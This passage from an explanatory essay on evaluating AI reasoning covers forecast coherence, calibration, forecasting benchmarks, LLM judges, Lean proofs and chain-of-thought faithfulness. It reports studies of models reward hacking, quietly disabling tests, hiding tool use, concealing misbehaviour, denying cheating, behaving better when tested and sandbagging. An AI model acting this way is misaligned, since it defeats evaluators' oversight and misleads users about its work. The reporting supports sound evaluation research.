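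Finally, adding irrelevant words to a question shouldn't change the answer. Andrews and Sarkar gave models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in separate sessions, about 14 related events on the next trading day. They then added remarks such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". These remarks made one model, GPT-OSS-120B, significantly less coherent. The worst remarks, which expressed optimism or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, increased its incoherence by up to ten times.

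Without such remarks, GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested. A bookmaker could have made a guaranteed profit of about 0.2p per pound against it, compared with 20p against Mistral Small 3.2. Its mistakes weren't random, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. But its incoherence almost disappeared when it was given all 14 questions at once. It could evidently make its answers agree when it had them together, but most users ask one question at a time.

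Models that pass the easy negation check can fail harder ones. Suppose a model thinks there is a 60% chance that a news source is careful, and that a report is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% likely if it isn't. It should give the report a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven recent models for each of these numbers separately, on problems where they had to judge the source from its record. The models nearly always passed the simple checks. On the harder one, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed by less than 2 percentage points on average, but several others did much worse. Human judgment may follow a similar pattern. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes a tendency for people's probabilities for a hypothesis and its opposite to add up to about one, while their probabilities for three or more exhaustive hypotheses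 add up to more than one.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from persistently incoherent ones. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average mismatch. Most of GLM's mismatch varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Much of Gemini's persisted across all three wordings, and averaging wouldn't remove that part.

In all seven models, larger mismatches went with larger errors, partly because when two routes to the same probability disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. This makes the check useful to someone who can't look up the answer, but it doesn't show which route is wrong. When Gemini's answers clashed, the direct answer was usually further from the truth, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 it was usually the answer built up from parts.

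### Coherent and wrong

Before each of ten tennis matches, a reasoner could give the eventual loser a probability of 1 of winning and the eventual winner a probability of 0. The probabilities for each match add up to 1, and the reasoner can combine them into forecasts for any set of matches without contradicting itself. No bookmaker could guarantee a profit against it by arithmetic alone, although one who knew some tennis could expect to make money. Its Brier score is 1, the worst possible. The incoherent model that gave rain a probability of 0.7 could have scored no worse than 0.49 on that forecast.

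Such a reasoner can't learn from evidence either, because the usual updating rule never raises a probability from zero. Andrews and Sarkar give a similar example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

In practice, coherence and accuracy tend to go together. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two across 15 models. But they also suggest using the bookmaker's profit as a training signal, which would make it subject to Goodhart's law. A model could get a perfect score by becoming certain of one arbitrary outcome. If the negation check were the only test, it could answer 50% to everything. A developer who trains for coherence therefore has to reward accuracy too, which again requires an answer key.

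### Does confidence match accuracy?

Some models are much better calibrated than others. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in its answers to research questions but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the ordinary version of the test and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

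*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private questions. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, so a capability score would have been a poor guide to which model's confidence to trust. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, but one person's score is weak evidence about people in general.

Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra had given each of the 87 conjectures a 10% chance, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but its estimates wouldn't have helped a mathematician decide which to try first. Its actual estimates were badly calibrated but more useful for making that choice.

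### Asking about the future

Nobody can leak the answers to questions about the future, but testers may have to wait months for them. Many researchers have therefore used backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened, as if from an earlier date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains how backtests let answers leak to the model.

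The choice of questions can reveal the answer. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. In a 2025 backtest, a model could deduce that the answer is "no" from the fact that it is already settled, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Date-restricted searches can also reveal later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became world-famous only in the pandemic. A model's official cutoff date is unreliable too. GPT-4o responded that it had no knowledge of events after October 2023 until the researchers told it that its knowledge ended in November. It then gave the date of a meeting that month between the American and Chinese presidents, though it might have guessed the date, since the press had already discussed a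 possible visit.

Tests on unresolved questions avoid these leaks, and AI systems now do well on them. The best known is ForecastBench. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The top system came from the company Cassi AI.

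Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions. New systems also enter every two weeks, so one may come out ahead by chance. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute that runs ForecastBench acknowledges that the comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time and plans a new round of human forecasts.

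Copying is a more serious problem. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that someone who submitted that price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where always saying 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they did worse than a copier would. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market price, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest to being demonstrably better were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the price.

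Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids some of this by hiding its professional forecasters' predictions from the AI systems. In spring 2026, a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. The bots finished 1.25 points per question behind, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, they had been 20 points behind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap was 0.26 points by that summer, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Two tests with different weaknesses therefore suggest rough parity between the best AI systems and the best human forecasters.

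A forecaster who gambles can finish above honest forecasters at the top of a leaderboard, as in tournaments for people. Gambling works especially well when many questions depend on the same evenly balanced election. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who picks a winner and assumes that result in every other prediction has about a 50% chance of an excellent score. A hundred such questions may also provide little more evidence than one.

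A good record on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional or causal ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Causal questions are harder to score, because nobody can rerun the election with a different winner. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to solve this problem with the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

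Forecasts of AI progress have been poor. In summer 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it went on to solve one. Alexander writes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One miss could be bad luck, but well-calibrated forecasters would sometimes have overestimated it.

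## What happens when a model exploits the test or knows it is being tested?

Puzzles, coherence checks and forecasting questions work only if the model tries to do the task it was given. Some models score well without doing the task, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking is closely related to the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. In June 2026, it left evaluators unable to say how capable one of OpenAI's leading models was.

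### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has a set of more than 100 programming tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. Models usually complete the short tasks and fail more of the long ones. METR uses the results to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. A horizon of 11 hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person 11 hours, not that the model can work for 11 hours.

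METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task didn't allow. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended mostly on how it scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
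|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A simplified example shows how the figures can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts twenty tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves eight honestly, cheats on eight and fails four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if cheating counts as success, and 67% if the examiner excludes those attempts. If the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, these rates imply time horizons of about 11, 64 and 32 hours.

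METR's usual rule is to count cheating as failure. That suits a customer who wants honest work, but it can underestimate the model, which might have been able to do the task properly. Counting cheating as success assumes that the model could have done the task properly, and gives an estimate of 270 hours. That is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, while the longest tasks in the set take about a day. Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated assumes that they are a representative sample of tasks, although it may have cheated mostly on the ones it found hard. Leaving them out also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval around the estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work.

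METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Even 11.3 hours isn't a safe minimum, because any cheating that METR missed counts as honest success. METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. This is reasonable if cheating is the only problem, since cheating usually makes a model look better than it is. It would be less reasonable if the model were hiding what it could do. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR writes that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

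### Cheating when honest work can't succeed

METR's estimates depend on how well it detects cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering two coding benchmarks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. It tells the models to follow the instructions, so an honest model should score zero and any pass is a sign of cheating.

On problems adapted from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% when one test expected a wrong answer, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On shorter problems from another benchmark, it passed only 2.9% of those with one such test. On the contradictory versions of the short problems, its cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with one that told it to stop and explain if a test was faulty. On the SWE-bench problems, letting GPT-5 flag a task for a human reduced its cheating rate from 54% to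 9%, but the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Asking a model not to cheat doesn't always work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results of an earlier METR experiment in which a model cheated in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" to the prompt left the rate at 80%. When the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95%.

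ImpossibleBench shows what models do when honest work is certain to fail, so its cheating rates can't be applied to ordinary tasks. But ordinary benchmarks contain some impossible tasks by accident, such as those with faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. A model that passes one of these may have done so by ignoring the instructions.

### Cheating when honest work could succeed

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks, such as processing data and speeding up programs, that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. Software recorded every action, so a run could count as both correct and dishonest.

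| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with cheating, standard tasks | Runs with cheating, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

A test that counted only completed tasks would have shown almost no difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and o3. The harder tasks took more work to complete honestly but offered the same shortcuts, and all 13 models cheated more on them. The increase for Opus 4.5 was small enough that it could have been chance, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in every model.

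Thaman then restricted the models' access to files and made the checks stricter. The average cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed only fell from 83.2% to 82.8%. In one case, o3 took a shortcut when it was available and solved the task honestly when it wasn't. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may therefore underestimate a model's ability.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to build 30 programs, from a small file reader to the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that checked whether the features worked together. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones, by 43 to 48 percentage points for the coding agent Claude Code. The gap tended to grow with the size of the program. For the worst tenth of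 runs, it was at least 27 points larger for every tenfold increase in the amount of code.

Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but the term seems too broad. A programmer who builds every feature carefully but fails to make them work together has written bad software without gaming the tests. SpecBench is stronger evidence that visible tests overstate a program's quality than that agents cheat.

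Other researchers have tried to detect cheating directly. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that an AI judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and that hidden tests added little. But in ImpossibleBench, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems and only 42% to 65% on the more complicated ones from SWE-bench. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, therefore built shortcuts into a set of coding tasks so that software can recognise when a model takes one.

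Evaluators cannot rely on asking a model whether it cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Cheating can account for most of a score. Rogero describes a study in which the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. If the auditor was right, only about 22 points of a 60% score would come from solutions the model had worked out itself.

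These rates are much higher than those for the worst behaviour in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. The difference is partly because Zhang counted only severe cases, while many benchmarks count any use of a forbidden shortcut.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

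Rogero calls the evidence mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. In ImpossibleBench, they generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Cursor found the same general trend, except among GPT models. In SpecBench, weaker models had the larger gaps.

Differences in the benchmarks' design may explain some of this disagreement. ImpossibleBench counts only exploits that work, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails looks honest. SpecBench counts any failure to make features work together, which is more common in weak models whether or not they cheat. The Reward Hacking Benchmark avoids both problems to some extent. Its two most successful models were Claude Opus 4.5, which never cheated on the standard tasks, and o3, which cheated more than all but one of the others, so capability alone can't explain the difference.

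In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. The company gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports how often each one cheats. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). At the other extreme, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026).

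Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Gray Swan reported on in the same month as Astra, cheated in 18.6% of runs, so being new is evidently not enough to keep a model's cheating rate low. The results are better evidence of differences between developers than of general improvement over time. Gray Swan and METR used different tasks, so Astra's low rate can't be compared directly with GPT-5.6 Sol's high one.

An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a model's serious weakness on one of them. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others would score 0.8% overall. Astra did much worse in a chess test outside the tracker. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told Astra that the test measured its own ability to play, but it used a separate chess program in all 20 games and didn't disclose this in its final output.

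### Does training teach models to favour the grader?

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat any exploit that earns a reward. The model might learn only a few specific tricks this way, or it might learn a more general strategy of doing whatever it predicts the grader will reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested the second possibility on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. They trained each version on invented documents that described OpenAI's leadership and the grader as wanting different things. Then they gave each version a task in which it had made a promise. It could keep the promise, as the leadership would want, or break it to finish the task, as the grader would want.

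On several tasks, the models sided with the grader more often as reinforcement learning went on. Versions from late in training broke promises to be honest when they believed that the grader cared more about finishing the task. The researchers changed the models' beliefs through training, so they didn't have to mention the grader's preferences in the prompt, which the models might have taken as a sign of a test.

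This is good evidence that the models had learned something more general than a list of tricks. But the training run aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training, so the result doesn't show how the released o3 behaves. It also comes from a single run at one company.

The Reward Hacking Benchmark provides weaker evidence from another company's models. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same pretrained model. V3 learned mainly from examples and cheated in 0.6% of runs, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement and cheated in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman doesn't attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning. Among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, those trained heavily with reinforcement learning to reason also cheated more.

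### Recognising a test

Besides exploiting a test's bugs, a model can work out which test it is taking and look for the answers. BrowseComp is a benchmark of over a thousand questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Rogero reports that in March 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes identified the benchmark and searched for the benchmark's answers. It succeeded twice and failed in 16 other attempts. The two successes can hardly have changed the score, but the model had identified BrowseComp without being told that it was taking it.

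Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often the model's chain of thought mentions that it is probably in a test. Transformer reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did this less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, in tests by the safety organisation Apollo Research. But the count misses any recognition the model doesn't write down, and OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised the tests just as often.

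Another method is to change what the model is told and see whether it behaves differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an extra line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

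peralice calls the results very tentative, since the work took only a couple of days. The experiment also tests how Fable 5.2 behaves when somebody announces a test, which is not the same as recognising one unaided. Still, the model did unusually well across the rest of peralice's benchmark, cheating about 10% of the time compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. (Gray Swan's test gave these two models the same score.) On a task from an ordinary benchmark with exploitable flaws, it cheated anyway. peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders and overstates its results about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and is mainly better at avoiding obvious traps.

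If a model cheats less when it recognises a test, its low cheating rate on traps would be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten, and cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test but 34% of the time otherwise, including in ordinary use. The tester would measure a cheating rate of about 10%, less than a third of the rate in ordinary use. Running more tests of the same kind would make this figure more precise but no closer to 34%.

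A model that knows it is being tested may behave better or worse. Recognising the test seems to have made Fable 5.2 more honest, but Opus 4.6 used the same kind of knowledge to look for the answers.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it and would probably have noticed something worse. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

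This argument is plausible, but it makes test results very hard to use, because a clean record could come from an honest model or from one that deceives successfully. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests can't distinguish the two, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. This uncertainty makes Gray Swan's low rates for OpenAI and Anthropic harder to interpret, but it gives no reason to think the models with high rates are any safer.

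### Doing badly on purpose

A conscript who wants to stay out of the army might deliberately misread an eye chart. A language model could also deliberately give wrong answers to questions it can answer, which researchers call sandbagging. This is most concerning in tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, because a developer may conclude from a low score that the model is safe to release.

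Experiments have shown that models can deliberately underperform on tests. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues instructed models, including GPT-4, to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and their scores on general questions stayed largely the same. That year, Apollo Research also let several models find a document warning that a high score in arithmetic would lead to the removal of some of their abilities. Some of the models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then got many more answers wrong. Both experiments gave the models a reason to fail, so neither shows how often models underperform without one.

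Apollo compared a model's scores when it had a reason to do well with its scores when it had a reason to do badly. A tester can also look for scores lower than guessing would produce. Guessing on 100 four-option questions should give about 25 right answers, and the chance of getting ten or fewer is only about one in 7,000. A model that scores ten probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But a more careful model could answer at random and score about 25, the same as a model that knows nothing.

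A third method is to train the model briefly on a few correct answers. If its score then rises much more than learning from those examples could explain, the model probably already had the ability. This works less well if the model can resist the training or if the testers have too few good examples.

A model can score low on a test even when it has the ability being tested, although testers usually treat a low score as a sign that it doesn't. Sometimes the format of the test gets in the way, as it did for babies with poor control of their hands. The babies succeeded once that obstacle was removed, but a model that is deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging, may fail the improved test too. Because cheating can make a score too high and sandbagging can make it too low, a tester who can't rule out either one doesn't know which way to correct the result.

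### Is a model that cheats reasoning badly?

Decision theory judges a choice by how well it serves the chooser's goals, whatever those are. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task honestly and a 90% chance of getting the marks by an exploit. If marks are its only goal, the exploit is the better choice. If the examiner catches 80% of exploits and gives them no marks, the exploit's chance of success falls to 18%, and honest work is better. On a harder task, where honest work succeeds only 10% of the time, the exploit is better even at that detection rate.

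Models may never make such a calculation, but in the Reward Hacking Benchmark they behaved much as if they did. They cheated more when honest work became harder and less when Thaman made the exploits harder. Among models that showed their working, 72% of the cheating runs explicitly justified the shortcut, usually as more efficient. This looks more like competent reasoning towards a high score than like confusion.

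A model might also have misunderstood the task. Hoang thought that "your ability" at chess could reasonably include the programs available to the model, particularly if the model was trained to use tools. When Hoang added a definition that limited the phrase to the model's own thinking, Astra didn't use the chess program in any of five games. Astra had used it in all 20 earlier games, so the change is very unlikely to be luck, even with so few new games. The original result was therefore partly a false fail, like some of the wrong answers to the Linda problem. The ambiguity doesn't fully excuse the model, because it could have mentioned the program in its final output.

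Misunderstanding can't explain every case. Zhang found agents that wrote in their working that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it. They had drawn the right conclusion about what the user wanted and acted against it. The o3 versions that broke their promises also changed their behaviour depending on what they believed the grader wanted, which suggests different goals rather than a failure to understand.

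Cheating is unsound reasoning when it depends on a bad inference. For example, a model might wrongly conclude that its user would be happy with invented results, or later rely on them as if they were real. A model that knows the results are invented, and reports them anyway to get a high score, may have made no mistake in logic or probability. A customer would be right to reject either model, but teaching a model more logic would help only with the first, and might make the second better at cheating.

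## Is it better to examine the steps than the answers?

In early 2025, the best language models could match top human contestants in mathematics competitions that ask only for a number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could also write proofs. They gave 11 models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), starting within hours of the problems' release. Four experts marked the solutions, two for each problem.

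The best model scored 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%, and seven of the 11 scored less than 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with about 25%, was the only model released before the contest to score more than 5%. Yet *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models often outperformed the top 1% of human participants.

One USAMO problem is to find every positive whole number *k* that makes a certain expression a whole number. A model could try a few values, find that the even ones work, and guess the right answer without proving it. Petrov and colleagues found that models often generalised from small cases in this way. The model o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed to have solved it.

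Some of the mistakes seemed to come from training on final answers. Developers teach models to put the answer in a box so that a program can find and check it. On the problem about *k*, the model QwQ worked out that all even numbers qualify, then put only 2 in the box.

Models soon became much better at proofs. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which was enough for a gold medal. A year later a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored all 42, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the IMO's president, who said that graders found most of DeepMind's 2025 solutions easy to follow. So the low scores of early 2025 revealed a real weakness in the models of the time, but not a lasting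 limit on language models. (The comparison isn't exact, because DeepMind had given its system a collection of good solutions and some general tips on IMO problems.)

Research-level proofs are harder to mark. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a test in which mathematicians accepted a proof as "basically correct" if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix. Some proofs were so close to this threshold that the final scores were uncertain.

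### Who marks the proofs?

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. But the judge has to reason about the proof, so testing whether it reasons well requires another way to mark its verdicts. A second judge used for this would need the same testing.

Petrov and colleagues asked three models to mark the USAMO proofs, and gave them the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of good marking. The table shows the marks out of 42 for four of the models that wrote proofs.

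| Model that wrote the proofs | Experts' mark | o4-mini's mark | o3-mini's mark | Claude 3.7's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 23.3 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 | 17.1 |

The judge o3-mini gave QwQ its highest mark, although the experts thought QwQ's proofs were nearly worthless. The marks from o4-mini were closest to the experts', but they favoured models from its own developer, OpenAI.

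Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested 20 models as judges. They took correct solutions to the same USAMO problems and planted errors that should lose a certain number of marks. Two experts marked the 48 resulting proofs from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark only 58% of the time, but were within one mark of each other 85% of the time. None of the models agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. Expert marking is therefore the best standard available for written proofs, but a difference of one mark means little.

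Judges have other biases when they compare ordinary answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested 12 language models as judges and found that they kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the order of the two answers was reversed. A tester can ask for each verdict in both orders and discard the inconsistent ones, but would lose about a third of the comparisons. The judges also tended to favour answers from related models, by 5 to 11 percentage points in nine of the 12 judge-model pairings examined.

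On average, the judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. Some of that preference may be reasonable, since a longer answer can be more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from completeness by padding some answers and cutting others short. All five of its judges usually preferred a complete answer to a truncated one. Most also generally preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones, so a tester can't correct every judge's marks in the same way.

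Much depends on what the tester asks. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studied explanations of why a system had denied someone's request, and whether acting on them would fix the problem. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings would rank a randomly chosen useful explanation above a randomly chosen useless one only 56% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers asked one of the judges about the outcome instead, the figure rose to 97%. But they knew this judge was good enough only because they could check the outcomes exactly.

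Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, will reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time. But if all three give extra marks for confident writing, a majority vote won't remove that bias.

### What a proof checker certifies

In mathematics, a proof checker can replace most of the judge's reasoning with fixed rules. Lean, a popular proof checker, is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

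Suppose we want to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. On paper we might write that *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, so *a* + *b* is clearly even. In Lean, the proof has to supply a number that gives *a* + *b* when doubled, which is *m* + *n*, and justify the equation 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*) from the rules of arithmetic. Lean's automated tools can often fill in such details, but the kernel still checks the result. o3-mini called a crucial step trivial, and Lean would not accept that as a proof of the step.

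The kernel could contain a bug, but it is small enough for experts to study, and programmers have written separate checkers that can test the same proofs. So we still have to trust a short program and a few rules, but not another judge's opinion.

Someone also has to check that the formal theorem means what it is supposed to mean. With Lean's counting numbers, for example, 3 − 5 is 0, because there are no negative numbers. A person who forgets this could state the wrong theorem, and the kernel would accept a correct proof of it. Petrov and colleagues point out that a checker can also reject an otherwise valid proof because of a minor error, which seems harsh if the aim is to measure how well someone reasons.

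A proof that the kernel accepts is sound wherever it came from, even if Block's memorising machine printed it from its list. That is enough for a mathematician who only needs the theorem. But someone who uses the same system to assess a witness or diagnose a patient has no kernel to reject its mistakes. To judge the reasoner, we need evidence of how it reached its answer.

### Does the written working produce the answer?

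A model's chain of thought can serve as this kind of evidence only if it is faithful, meaning that it shows the process that produced the answer. Working can be faithful and still be full of mistakes. It can also be flawless but unfaithful, as when a pupil copies an answer from a friend and then writes out a correct method.

Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

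Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. The hints changed their answers in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% when it was attributed to a Stanford professor, and 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, which may partly explain the higher figures.

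Users who see only the final answer learn much less. A rough keyword count suggested that about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of their final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open models, the figures were 93% and 0%.

These percentages depend heavily on how the cases are classified. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and found overall faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by another. The methods disagreed most about the professor's hint, with rates of 53.9% and 97.3%. The stricter method required the working to rely on the hint, while the looser one often accepted a mention. Suppose a model writes that the professor favours C, says it will work out the answer for itself, and then invents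 an argument for C. It has mentioned the hint but hidden its influence. Because the two methods measure different things, a single "faithfulness score" lacks clear construct validity, as do many tests of reasoning.

### Which steps matter?

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step of a model's working affected its final answer. They had the model finish its solution 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, then compared how often it reached the original answer. While solving one geometry problem, a model wrote two similar remarks about a possible error. The first made no difference, but the second led it to find a misplaced point and raised its chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct, from about 52% to 94%.

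For one small model, only about 2% of the steps had a clear effect, but some of the others may still have been necessary. If a model carries the one every time it adds 36 and 59, that step never changes its chance of success, although the method wouldn't work without it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a step can be logically necessary and still score zero on their measure.

Their more worrying result is that other models could rarely identify the important steps by reading the text. Du and colleagues trained several judges for this task. In solutions that ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of the steps that the stronger judges ranked highest did matter. In correct solutions, only 8% to 16% did, although measurement noise limited the achievable figure to about 72%. The experiments used fairly small models, and larger ones might produce clearer working. But we can't assume that the steps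 that look important are the ones that produced the answer.

### Rewarding good-looking steps

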